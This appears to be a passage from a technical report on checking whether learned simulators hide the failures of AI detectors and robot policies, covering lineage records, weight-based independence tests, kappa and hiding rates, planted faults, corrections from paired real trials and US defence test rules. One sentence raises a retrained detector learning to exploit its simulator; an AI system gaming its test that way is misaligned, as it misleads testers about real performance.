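Products with different names can share components, which such a record would show. *CSF* (2026), a paper on tracing the origin of image generators, reports that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use the same two text encoders, although their backbones differ. One of these encoders, T5-XXL, is also used in Cosmos-Predict2, so all three generators may make the same errors in encoding a prompt.

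Governments have started to recommend similar records for security reasons. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and in May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a version for AI. The recommended entries include each model's producer, a hash of its weights and its lineage. Its examples of lineage are known derivative models and the predecessor models that developers used for fine-tuning or distillation (training a new model to imitate another's outputs). Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* notes that the guidance also covers the datasets used throughout a model's life. The guidance is voluntary, and a developer who followed only its examples of lineage could leave out an encoder used only to compute a loss.

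The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) proposes a record that includes the models and datasets used for evaluation, validation and testing, so it would cover a simulator. According to one of the people behind the proposal, quoted in CyberScoop, such records are scarce because customers don't ask for them, and customers don't ask because suppliers don't provide them.

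A hash is a short code computed from a file. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash completely. Matching hashes can therefore confirm that two developers used exactly the same encoder. If one of them fine-tuned it first, the hashes will differ, and a tester has to compare the weights themselves to detect the shared origin.

### Comparing the weights

A network computes intermediate values, called hidden units, between its input and output. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with the weights leading into and out of them doesn't change the function the network computes. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but keeps the order, so unit 37 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 37 of the original. Two models that started from separate random weights have no such correspondence between their units.

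Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. They measure the similarity $S$ between the weights of two models, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Then they shuffle the units of the first model at random $T$ times and measure the similarity again after each shuffle $\pi_t$. In its standard form, the result of such a test is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : S(\pi_t(\theta_1), \theta_2) \ge S(\theta_1, \theta_2)\}}{T+1}$$

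where $\#$ counts the shuffles that match the second model at least as well as the original order does. If the two models are independent, the original order is just another random order, and a small $p$ is unlikely. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.01, which means that no shuffle did as well as the original.

To get stronger evidence without running billions of shuffles, Zhu and colleagues pair up the units of the two models to maximize their total similarity. In related models, the best pairing puts unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on through thousands of units, which could hardly happen by chance.

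The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 language models with the same architecture, with $p$ smaller than $10^{-300}$. One of the related models had received further training on 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the amount used for the original. Clear traces of the ancestor evidently remain in the weights even after long fine-tuning, but these traces do not prove that a blind spot survived too.

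A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the problem with a quantity that shuffling cannot change. Many networks consist of blocks that compute a correction and add it to their input. One weight matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, leads into the block's hidden units and another, $W_{\text{out}}$, leads out of them. Shuffling the units with a permutation matrix $P$ turns these into $PW_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}P^\top$. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix, their product stays the same:

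$$(W_{\text{out}}P^\top)(PW_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}} = M$$

Part of $M$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which training produces in unrelated models too. Thakur and Khoury subtract it, leaving the residual signature

$$R = M - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

where $d$ is the width of the block's input. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the signatures of corresponding blocks, so it is near 1 for close relatives and near 0 for unrelated models. Three models derived from LLaMA-2 scored 0.996, 0.995 and 0.336 against the original. The lowest score belonged to CodeLlama, which had gone through extensive further training. Seven separately trained models with the same dimensions all scored 0.0004 or less.

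Both methods count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if they learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same text, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Their exact tests gave $p$-values between 0.06 and 0.93, so the tests correctly detected no common ancestor. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distilled models scored about 0.002 against the models they imitated. A distilled detector could copy many of its teacher's mistakes, so a tester who had checked only the weights could miss the detector's failures when using a simulator built on the teacher.

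### A false match between two Pythia models

If a contractor refuses to hand over a model's weights, a tester can compare only outputs. Nikolic and colleagues proposed a test that gives two language models the same prompts, counts how often their next words match, and compares the result with the figures for unrelated models. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this test fails for Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-1.4b-deduped, which were trained separately, one on a large text collection and the other on the same collection without its duplicates.

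| Model compared with Pythia-1.4b | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|
| First fine-tuned version | 0.821 |
| Pythia-1.4b-deduped (separately trained) | 0.798 |
| Second fine-tuned version | 0.771 |
| Ten unrelated models | 0.488–0.645 |

Pythia-1.4b resembled a separately trained model more than it resembled one of its own fine-tuned versions. The test wrongly classified Pythia-1.4b and the separately trained model as related, with $p \approx 0.00001$.

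The result is wrong about ancestry but useful to a tester checking a simulator for common-mode errors, because the two models do behave alike, presumably from learning from nearly the same text. The weight-based tests would have classified the models as unrelated.

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a different test that needs a log of the order in which the original model received its training examples. Models predict recent training examples better, so a derived model should predict the later examples in the log slightly better than the earlier ones. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, $p$ was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. The model published as Pythia-2.8b-deduped showed no trace of the order of the deduplicated data ($p = 0.91$) but a very strong trace of the order of the full data ($p \approx 10^{-60}$). They conclude that it is probably mislabelled, and if so, a tester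 who relied on the label would have recorded the wrong dataset.

### Linking a generator to a detector

The exact test by Zhu and colleagues requires two models with the same architecture, and Thakur and Khoury's method requires the same number of blocks and the same width. A scene generator and a detector rarely meet either condition.

Zhu and colleagues also have a looser test for models of different architectures. It pairs up the hidden units twice, using two different sets of values from inside each block, and checks whether the two pairings agree. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had probably gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The test's output behaved like a $p$-value on the 141 unrelated pairs among the 21 models, but there is no proof that it always will, and all the models were language models.

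The evidence for image models is more limited. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports success in recognising fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) found that an existing method for reconstructing family trees failed even when the descendants differed only in training time.

Radwan (2026), in *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, compared the features of image encoders with different architectures. A related pair had a 92% chance of scoring higher on similarity than an unrelated pair, but attempts to reconstruct a full family tree failed. Radwan also found that the main directions in which features vary are much the same in separately trained encoders. Similar features are therefore weak evidence of a common ancestor. Encoders with similar features may still discard the same details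 even if they have no common ancestor, though Radwan did not compare their errors.

None of these experiments tried to link a generator to a detector. The most promising way to do so is to avoid the difference in architecture by extracting the encoder from each product and comparing the two, provided both products contain one as a separate part. Zhu and colleagues did something similar with StripedHyena, a language model with a hybrid architecture, and found that its developers had probably taken some of its parts from Mistral-7B. This won't work for an encoder that was used only in the generator's training loss, so in that case the tester has to rely on the lineage record.

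### Error consistency

Even a complete family tree does not tell a tester how often two models err together. The usual measure is error consistency, or kappa, which compares two classifiers image by image:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Kappa is 1 if they err on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance.

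Suppose one detector is right on 90% of images and another on 80%. If they were independent, both would be right on $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$ and both wrong on $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$, so the expected agreement is 0.74. If the observed agreement is 0.86, then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.46$$

The maximum possible kappa depends on the two detectors' error rates. If one is wrong on 10% of images and the other on 20%, the first can't share all of the second's errors, so agreement can't exceed 0.90 and kappa can't exceed 0.62. A kappa of 0.46 is three quarters of that limit.

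Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa is also noisy. They estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random set of trials from the existing ones, allowing duplicates, and recalculating kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. When they added intervals to a published comparison of 52 image models with people, the intervals of models ranked next to each other overlapped, so much of the ranking was uncertain.

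Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. When accuracy is near 100%, a few errors determine the whole result. If one classifier makes no errors, kappa is 0 no matter how many the other makes.

### Hidden failures in paired trials

Paired trials allow the same calculation for a single system, by comparing its pass/fail results in reality with those in simulation. A high kappa is good here, because it means that the simulator reproduces the system's failures case by case.

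In an earlier example, a detector missed 20 of 100 vehicles in reality and 20 in simulation, but only five were the same vehicles. The observed agreement is 0.70 and the expected agreement is 0.68, so kappa is only 0.06. When the pass rate $s$ is the same in reality and in simulation, as it is here, the hiding rate follows directly from kappa:

$$h = (1 - \kappa)\,s$$

With $\kappa = 0.0625$ and $s = 0.8$, the hiding rate is 75%, which matches the 15 hidden failures out of 20.

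If the pass rates differ, kappa alone can mislead, because it treats hidden failures and false alarms alike. The following simulators each have 1,000 paired trials, with pass rates of 90% and 80% and an agreement of 0.86, as in the example with two detectors:

| | Simulator too hard | Simulator too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in both | 780 | 780 |
| Pass only in reality (false alarm) | 120 | 20 |
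| Pass only in simulation (hidden failure) | 20 | 120 |
| Fail in both | 80 | 80 |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Hiding rate | 20% | 60% |

A tester should therefore report the hiding rate next to kappa.

Both figures also need a breakdown by difficulty. Suppose half of the scenes are clear and half are foggy, and the detector passes 95% of the clear scenes and 50% of the foggy ones, both in reality and in simulation. If the simulated passes were distributed at random within each half, kappa would be 0 in each but 0.25 over all scenes, solely because the simulator makes foggy scenes harder than clear ones.

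Pooling can also hide a problem. These are the figures for the worked example in which 90% of situations are easy and 10% are hard:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between reality and simulation | 99.95% | 68% | 96.8% |
| Kappa | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Hiding rate | 5% | 80% | 66% |

The simulator misses two thirds of the failures despite an agreement of 96.8%. Within a band of similar difficulty, the real failure rate $m(x)$ varies little, so its covariance with $h(x)$ can distort the result less.

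Testers have to set the difficulty bands without using the results of the system under test or of models trained on the same data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *LAION-C*. They chose six distortions unlikely to appear in web-scale training data, applied each to pictures at five levels of intensity, and had 19 people classify the results in a laboratory. For camouflaged vehicles, the bands could depend on distance, on how much of the vehicle is covered and on how often people find it.

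A thousand paired trials in every band would be too expensive for most military programmes, but the precision of the estimated hiding rate depends on the number of real failures. If the simulator hides 32 of 40 failures, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 90%, which is wide but enough to reject the simulator. At the failure rates in the example, 40 failures would take about 100 trials in the hard band and 4,000 in the easy one, so testers learn most from trials in hard conditions.

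### Two detectors on two generators

Paired trials measure how many failures a simulator hides, but not whether it hides them because it shares something with the system. A crossed test looks for the effect of sharing, and it needs no real trials. Suppose detector A and generator 1 use one encoder, and detector B and generator 2 use another. Each detector processes scenes from each generator, with these pass rates:

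| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | **0.97** | 0.93 |
| Detector B | 0.92 | **0.94** |

The interaction is the difference between the detectors on generator 1 minus the difference between them on generator 2:

$$(0.97 - 0.92) - (0.93 - 0.94) = 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06$$

Each detector scores highest on the generator that shares its encoder, and the leading detector changes from one generator to the other. This suggests that sharing an encoder raises the score, by an average of 0.03 for each matched pair. If A were simply the better detector, it would lead by about as much on both generators, and the interaction would be near zero. If generator 1 simply drew easier scenes, both detectors would score higher on it. A general difference in difficulty also cannot explain why the lead changes.

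Chance could also produce such a pattern. With 1,000 separate scenes for each of the four pass rates, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about 0.03, so 0.06 is distinguishable from zero. With 200 scenes for each, the margin is about 0.07, so chance could explain a result of 0.06. Running both detectors on the same scenes usually narrows the margin.

A clear interaction does not prove that the encoder is the cause. Detector A may be good at woodland scenes, which generator 1 happens to draw often, or the two may have been trained on the same photographs. Testers can narrow down the cause by giving both generators the same list of scenes and by adding detectors and generators for each encoder, much as *SILENCER* ran seven language models on one another's tests.

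A more serious limitation is that the interaction cannot reveal errors common to all the generators. The pass rate of detector $d$ on generator $g$ can be written as

$$P_{dg} = r_d + e_g + c + s_{dg}$$

where $r_d$ is the detector's real pass rate, $e_g$ is the effect of that generator's own errors on every detector, $c$ is the effect of errors that all the generators make, and $s_{dg}$ is the extra advantage of that particular pair. The interaction is

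$$(P_{A1} - P_{B1}) - (P_{A2} - P_{B2}) = s_{A1} - s_{B1} - s_{A2} + s_{B2}$$

The terms $r_d$, $e_g$ and $c$ have cancelled. If neither generator can draw a well-hidden tank, both detectors might pass only 70% of real scenes, which would make every figure in the table more than 20 points too high. The interaction would still be 0.06. An interaction of zero can likewise occur whether both generators are accurate or both leave the gun barrel exposed.

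### Planting known faults

Testers can also check a simulator by planting a weakness in a copy of the system under test and running the copy through the simulated test. If the copy passes, the simulator can't be relied on to expose that weakness in the original. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they insert small errors into a program and count how many its tests detect.

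Engineers could blur the camera images of the drone that has to avoid power lines, just enough to erase anything one or two pixels wide, and then fly it in the world model. It should hit the lines. If it has no more collisions than it did with the original images, the world model is probably leaving the lines out of its predictions.

The size of the drop in a detector's score matters too. Suppose engineers train a copy of the detector to ignore vehicles under netting, and netted vehicles appear in 10% of the simulated scenes. If the original passes nearly all of the scenes with netted vehicles, the copy's overall pass rate should be almost 10 percentage points lower. A drop of only two points would mean the copy still finds most of the simulated netted vehicles, perhaps because the generator drapes the nets too loosely.

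Engineers have to plant the fault without using the simulator. If they used the simulator's images to train the copy to ignore netted vehicles, the copy would learn to miss the simulator's version of netting, and the simulator would expose the fault even if that netting was unrealistic. They can avoid this by using real photographs or a mechanical change such as blurring. They should also confirm on real images that the copy fails as intended.

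The share of planted faults that a simulator exposes is a rough estimate of its sensitivity. If it exposes 14 out of 20, the 95% interval for its exposure rate is about 46% to 88%. Even if it exposes all 20, it could be missing up to 14% of such faults. These figures apply only to faults like the planted ones. Engineers plant weaknesses they have thought of, and those are probably easier to expose than ones that neither the detector's developers nor the simulator's have noticed.

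Planted faults could also directly measure the effect of sharing an encoder. Engineers would first plant a blind spot for thin lines in the policy's encoder alone and count the collisions in simulation. Then they would rebuild the world model on the same damaged encoder and count again. If the collisions disappear, the shared encoder is hiding the fault. This requires retraining the simulator, so it suits research better than routine testing.

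### Which check answers which question

| Question | Check | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| What do the simulator and the system have in common? | Lineage record | Full disclosure from both developers |
| Did they inherit weights from the same network? | Independence test on weights | The weights of both, or of the part they may share |
| How many real failures does the simulator hide? | Hiding rate and kappa, by difficulty | Paired trials that include real failures |
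| Does a generator favour related detectors? | Crossed test | At least two detectors and two generators |
| Would the simulator expose a particular weakness? | Planted faults | A copy of the system that engineers can alter |

Only the paired trials can reveal an error that every generator makes and that nobody thought to plant. The other checks take fewer resources and help testers choose which scenes to run in real trials, for example scenes that depend on an encoder shared by the simulator and the system it tests.

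## Correcting simulated results with real trials and different simulators

Testers can use paired trials both to measure how many failures a simulator misses and to correct the simulated score. If a shared encoder makes the simulated pass rate too high, testers can measure the excess from the pairs. They don't have to prove that the simulator and the system are independent, or even know what the two share.

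### Adding the average difference

Suppose testers run a system in $N$ simulated situations and count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. They also run $n$ paired trials, in which $Y_i$ is the real result of trial $i$ and $F_i$ is the simulated one. The corrected pass rate is the pass rate over the many simulated runs, $\bar{F}_N$, plus the average difference in the pairs:

$$\hat{s} = \bar{F}_N + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - F_i)$$

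If both sets of situations come from the same population, the expected value is $E[F] + E[Y] - E[F] = E[Y]$, the real pass rate. The simulator's own pass rate cancels out, however wrong it is. If the two sets are also separate, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - F)}{n}$$

and its square root is the standard error. Simulated runs are cheap, so testers can make the first part tiny. Only more real trials, or a simulator that agrees with them more often, can reduce the second.

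Say that a detector passes 98% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 200 paired trials it fails 12 times in reality, and the simulator shows 4 of those failures and raises no false alarms. The simulator is therefore too generous in 8 of the 200 pairs, or 4%, and the corrected pass rate is 94%. The table compares it with a better simulator that shows 10 of the 12 failures:

| | Shows 4 of 12 failures | Shows 10 of 12 failures |
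|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass rate | 98% | 95% |
| Average difference in the pairs | −4 points | −1 point |
| Corrected pass rate | 94% | 94% |
| Standard error, real trials alone | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Standard error after correction | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
| Real trials needed for that precision without a simulator | about 290 | about 1,040 |

The 200 real trials give 94% on their own, so the simulation only adds precision, by correcting for luck in the choice of situations. If the 200 happened to be harder than usual, the simulated pass rate in them might be 97% instead of 98%, and the formula would raise the result by one percentage point. A simulator that misses most failures gives little indication of whether the 200 were unusually hard.

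Hidden failures therefore inflate the simulator's score and remove most of its statistical value, and the correction fixes only the score. When real failures are rare, false alarms are absent and simulated runs are plentiful, each pair is worth roughly $1/h$ real trials, where $h$ is the hiding rate. A pair is therefore worth about one and a half real trials with the simulator that hides two thirds of the failures, and nearly six with the one that hides a sixth.

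False alarms also make the estimate less precise. If the detector also failed in the weaker simulator in six of the situations that it passes in reality, the standard error would be 1.9 points, and the testers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulation.

The standard error is unreliable when there are very few failures. If 20 pairs all pass in both reality and simulation, the correction and its calculated standard error are both zero, as if the correction were known exactly. According to *Physical AI*, 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is above 83.2%, at 95% confidence.

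### Control variates and prediction-powered inference

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula to survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator. In machine learning it is called prediction-powered inference, which combines a few trusted labels with many predictions from a model. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which people classify a small set of galaxies by eye and a model classifies a much larger set. In a test of a learned system, the real trials are the trusted labels and the simulated results are the predictions.

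*Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) points out that this is a direct instance of control variates, a standard way to sharpen an estimate with the help of a correlated quantity whose average is easier to measure. Control variates also allow a weight $\beta$ on the simulation:

$$\hat{s}_\beta = \bar{Y} + \beta\,(\bar{F}_N - \bar{F}_n)$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ and $\bar{F}_n$ are the real and simulated pass rates in the pairs. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the earlier formula, and $\beta = 0$ ignores the simulation. With the best possible weight, as Luo, Yang and colleagues show in *Sim2Val* (2025), the variance is

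$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. This is never worse than the real trials alone. For the simulator with six false alarms, the best weight is about 0.35, and it lowers the standard error from 1.9 points to 1.6.

In practice, testers have to estimate the weight from the pairs, and a bad estimate can make the result less precise than using the real trials alone. For data that follow a bell curve, Mani and colleagues find that the method improves on the real trials alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.07 for 200. They also show that using the same pairs to choose the weight and to calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too narrow. One remedy is to split the pairs in half and use each half to set the weight for the other.

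Correlation that arises only because some situations are harder than others is useful here, because a simulator that gets only the difficulty of each scene right can still make the estimated average more precise. Testers who want to measure the effect of a shared encoder have to remove this correlation.

### How many real trials the correction saves

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tried the method on recorded drives through intersections. They estimated the closest distance to another vehicle, averaged over drives. They had 138 real drives, each paired with its reconstruction in a learned simulator under the same driving policy, and 781 further simulated scenes. Real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the correction cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives. With only 781 extra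 scenes, even a perfect simulator could not have cut the variance by more than 85%.

Average distance is an easy case because a busy intersection brings other cars close in both the recording and its reconstruction. The two distances would therefore correlate even if the simulator handled rare near-collisions badly. A count of near-collisions would probably give a lower correlation and a smaller saving.

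The same method reduced the variance by only 0.3% for a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. The robot's simulated and real tracking errors had a correlation of 0.07 over 200 pairs, close to Mani and colleagues' threshold for any benefit. Luo and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used 50 of the pairs, so the variance fell by only 6%.

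Badithela and colleagues tested whether a robot arm that had learned to pick up a toy tomato could pick up other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They ran real trials on 60 objects, from five starting positions each, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding 700 more objects in simulation narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over 25% of the real trials they would have needed to match that width without simulation.

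For π0, a general-purpose policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. When the researchers kept only the three starting positions where π0 did best, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the simulation did not help. The real scores there varied less than the differences between real and simulated scores, so subtracting one from the other added noise. This is discouraging for acceptance tests, because the real scores of a system that is nearly ready for use will often vary just as little.

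Running more simulations does not overcome the limit. Badithela and colleagues increased the simulated runs to 50,000 by reusing objects, but their main method stopped improving at about 5,000. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, criticize such methods for the same limit and propose a different one. Before each real trial, their method uses the simulation to bet on whether the result will be above or below the running average, and it gives more weight to trials with larger bets. However, unequal weights can bias the estimate. Mahboob and colleagues prove that their method beats a plain average only when the gain in precision is greater than the square of that bias. The paired correction with $\beta = 1$ does not have this problem because it is unbiased.

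Scoring real trials on a finer scale may save more of them than using a simulator does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, cites a test that needs about 45% fewer real trials when it grades a robot's progress instead of recording only success or failure. Establishing one difference between policies took 80 pass/fail trials, but only 18 trials with a continuous score.

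### What makes a correction valid

The pairs have to represent the conditions in which people will use the system. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the method for delicate robot tasks, draws all its test situations from one population and randomly picks which to run in reality. Ordinary test programmes seldom choose their trials this way. Luo and colleagues note that engineers tend to collect data on interesting or dangerous scenes, and a correction measured on those would be too large for everyday use. Holding trials only on clear days would make the correction too small.

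Testers can still run more trials in hard conditions if they correct each band of difficulty separately and weight the results by how common each band is in use. In the worked example, where 10% of situations are hard and the simulator hides 80% of the failures in them, 200 pairs chosen at random give a standard error of about 1.3 points. Taking 100 pairs from each band reduces that to about 0.5 points. The weights have to be right, though. If hard situations make up 20% of use, the true failure rate is 8.8% instead of 4.9%, and testers could not detect the error from the trials.

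The simulated runs have to come from the same population too. Badithela and colleagues didn't have enough 3D models matching their own objects, so they took more from a public collection and removed any unlike those in the real set. If the remaining objects were still easier to grasp than the real ones, the corrected score would be too high.

The system must not change between the paired trials and the simulated runs. Suppose developers retrain the detector in the simulator after the trials, and its simulated pass rate rises from 98% to 99.5%. Subtracting the 4-point difference measured in the trials gives 95.5%, but the new version may have learned to exploit the simulator, in which case the difference is now larger than 4 points. The developers have to repeat the trials, or at least run a fresh sample of them.

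Old data can still help in a more limited role. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the result of each trial using data from earlier versions of the system, other regions or simulators, then corrects the predictions with real trials of the current version. One experiment estimated how far a driving policy trained in the United States would stray from the recorded path in Germany. Adding earlier American results to a smaller set of German ones cut the variance of the estimate by 15–20%. In another experiment, results from five earlier versions of a policy cut the variance by 38.4%, but a simulator stood in for reality.

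In the driving experiments, both the policy and the network that predicted its results used DINOv3 features. If DINOv3 discards a detail, the policy could therefore make a driving error that the network also fails to predict. The corrected average would still be right, because the real trials record the error whether or not the network predicted it. The shared encoder would make the estimate less precise, and the testers would see this as a wider margin of error.

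The simulator must also stay the same, and the developers must not tune it on the paired trials used for the correction. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible, which might make a simulator too easy. Separate paired trials correct for this on average.

Even a valid correction applies only to the average. A corrected pass rate of 94% does not identify the 6% of situations in which the system fails, and Luo and colleagues leave rare, severe outcomes to other methods.

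### Conditions without real trials

If jamming occurs in 10% of missions but only 1% of trials, testers can correct for the difference by counting each jammed trial ten times, though the result will have a wide margin of error. They can't make this correction if no trial involved jamming. Statisticians say that data lack support in a condition if they contain no observations of it.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for world models used to choose a robot's actions. Giving more weight to rarely recorded actions during training can help when there are few recordings of an action, but not when there are none. Generating more videos of an action averages out the randomness in the predictions but not the error they share. The remaining option is to carry out the missing actions and record what happens.

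They also devised a check that combines the model's estimated error with how well the training data cover the possible actions. In a simulated task of pushing objects around a table, the average regret (how far the chosen action fell short of the best one) was 0.06 for decisions that passed the check and 0.38 for those that did not. The visual quality of the videos did not separate good decisions from bad ones, so a convincing video of an untested condition cannot replace a trial.

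*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses generated images to help a classifier produce a short list of labels that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. This guarantee holds however poor the synthetic data are, and the method works with as few as 15 real examples. But those examples must come from the same population as the new case, so the guarantee would not cover a kind of camouflage that appeared only after the testers had collected them.

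Without further assumptions, an untested condition could have any effect on the pass rate. Suppose the corrected pass rate is 94% in the conditions that the trials covered, and a fifth of wartime missions will take place in other conditions. The system might pass all of those missions or none, so its overall pass rate is between 75% and 95%. A million more simulated missions would not narrow that range unless the testers assumed that the simulator is about as accurate in the untested conditions as in the tested ones. Common-mode errors are a reason to doubt that assumption, because conditions missing from the trials are often missing from the training data of both the simulator and the system.

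In defence, many of the missing conditions are wartime ones. An enemy keeps its newest jammers hidden and can change its camouflage after seeing what the system detects. Testers can build a stand-in for the jammer and fly against it, but the trials then give a correction only for the stand-in. Engineers and intelligence analysts have to judge how well that correction applies to the real jammer, and the margin of error from the trials does not include the uncertainty in their judgement.

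### Running a test in several simulators

Where real trials are impossible, testers can at least run the same situation in two simulators built in different ways. If one shows a pass and the other a failure, and repeated runs give the same results, at least one simulator is wrong about that situation. Repetition matters because a driving simulator may give different results when the same test is repeated (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*).

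Simulators often disagree about whether a system fails. Sorokin and colleagues ran one lane-keeping network on a 70-metre road with three curves. The car stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG. When they searched for failures with a single simulator, only 47% of the failures they found also occurred across simulators. Searching for roads on which two simulators failed together raised the share to 70%.

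Sorokin and colleagues call a failure invalid if other simulators do not reproduce it, and assume that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect. They did not check this with a real car. A failure that appears in only one simulator may be a false alarm, but it may also be a real failure that the others miss. Their method uses a classifier to predict which roads the simulators will disagree on, so that the search can skip them. A tester worried about missed failures could use the same classifier to choose roads for real trials.

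An earlier experiment did compare two simulators with an outside standard, a third simulator that closely imitates a real one-sixteenth-scale model car. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested lane-keeping networks in BeamNG, which models deformable bodies, and Udacity, which models rigid ones. They multiplied the failure probabilities from these two "digital siblings", so that the product is high only if both probabilities are. In four of six cases, the product predicted failures in the third simulator better than either sibling alone.

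For example, on certain roads with three curves, one network left the road in Udacity but not in BeamNG. The product was therefore zero, which correctly predicted that the network would stay on those roads in the third simulator. In one of the two cases where the product did not do best, BeamNG alone predicted better (0.774 against 0.742, where 1 is perfect), so adding a weak simulator to a good one can make predictions worse.

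Multiplying the probabilities suits developers who have a small budget and want to avoid chasing false alarms, but it also discards a real failure whenever one simulator hides it. Suppose a detector would fail in 40 situations and pass in 1,000, and two simulators each hide half of the failures and raise false alarms in 10% of the passes, independently of each other:

| Rule for reporting a failure | Real failures found | False alarms |
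|---|---|---|
| One simulator shows it | 20 of 40 | 100 |
| Both simulators show it | 10 of 40 | 10 |
| At least one of the two shows it | 30 of 40 | 190 |

A safety test should generally use the last rule and accept the extra false alarms, since engineers can investigate those.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Two simulated passes are more reassuring than one only if the simulators hide different failures. As with two programs written by separate teams, multiplying the rates at which the simulators hide failures gives the share hidden by both only if those rates are uncorrelated across situations. In the example with 40 failures, each simulator hides half, so two independent simulators would have 10 hidden failures in common. But if the 20 failures each simulator hides are the ones involving nets that neither can render, they have all 20 in common.

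Before any test, the chance that the detector fails in one of the 1,040 situations is 3.8%. A pass in one simulator lowers this to 2.2%, and a pass in a second, independent simulator lowers it to 1.2%. If the two hide the same failures, the chance after both passes is 2.4%, so the second pass gives no reassurance at all. (It is slightly above 2.2% because the second simulator's false alarms remove some good situations from those that passed.)

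Simulators may also be more alike than they appear. In half of Biagiola and colleagues' cases, a learned translator made each simulator's pictures realistic before the driving network processed them. Each simulator had its own translator, but all the translators learned from the same 5,000 real photographs. The driving networks had also trained on pictures from all three simulators. Learned simulators from separate companies could share errors too, since models from different developers often do. It is more promising to pair a learned scene generator with a simulator that uses hand-built vehicles and written equations for light, though thick smoke is hard for both.

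Two simulators can also agree on a failure that would not occur in reality. For example, a detector trained on photographs may fail in both because their images look slightly artificial, but work normally outdoors.

Testers who already have paired trials can measure the overlap without any more real ones. They use the second simulator to run the situations in which the system really failed. Suppose there are 12 real failures and each simulator misses 8 of them. If the misses were independent, we would expect both simulators to miss the same 5 or 6. If both missed the same 8, which would happen by chance only once in 495 times, the second simulator would have found no failure that the first had missed.

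## What US defence test rules require

Testers need real trials to correct a simulated score, so it matters whether the rules require any. The main rules for US weapons are in three documents from 2024. Two are manuals on operational testing, in which a military service's own test agency tests a system in realistic conditions. The third is an instruction on all kinds of simulation. None mentions pretrained networks, but several of their requirements could expose a common-mode error.

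### Independent test data

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Purpose | Relation to the training data | Available to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fit the model | | Yes |
| Validation | Check learning and adjust settings | Same population | Yes |
| Test | Assess the finished model | May be the same population | Yes |
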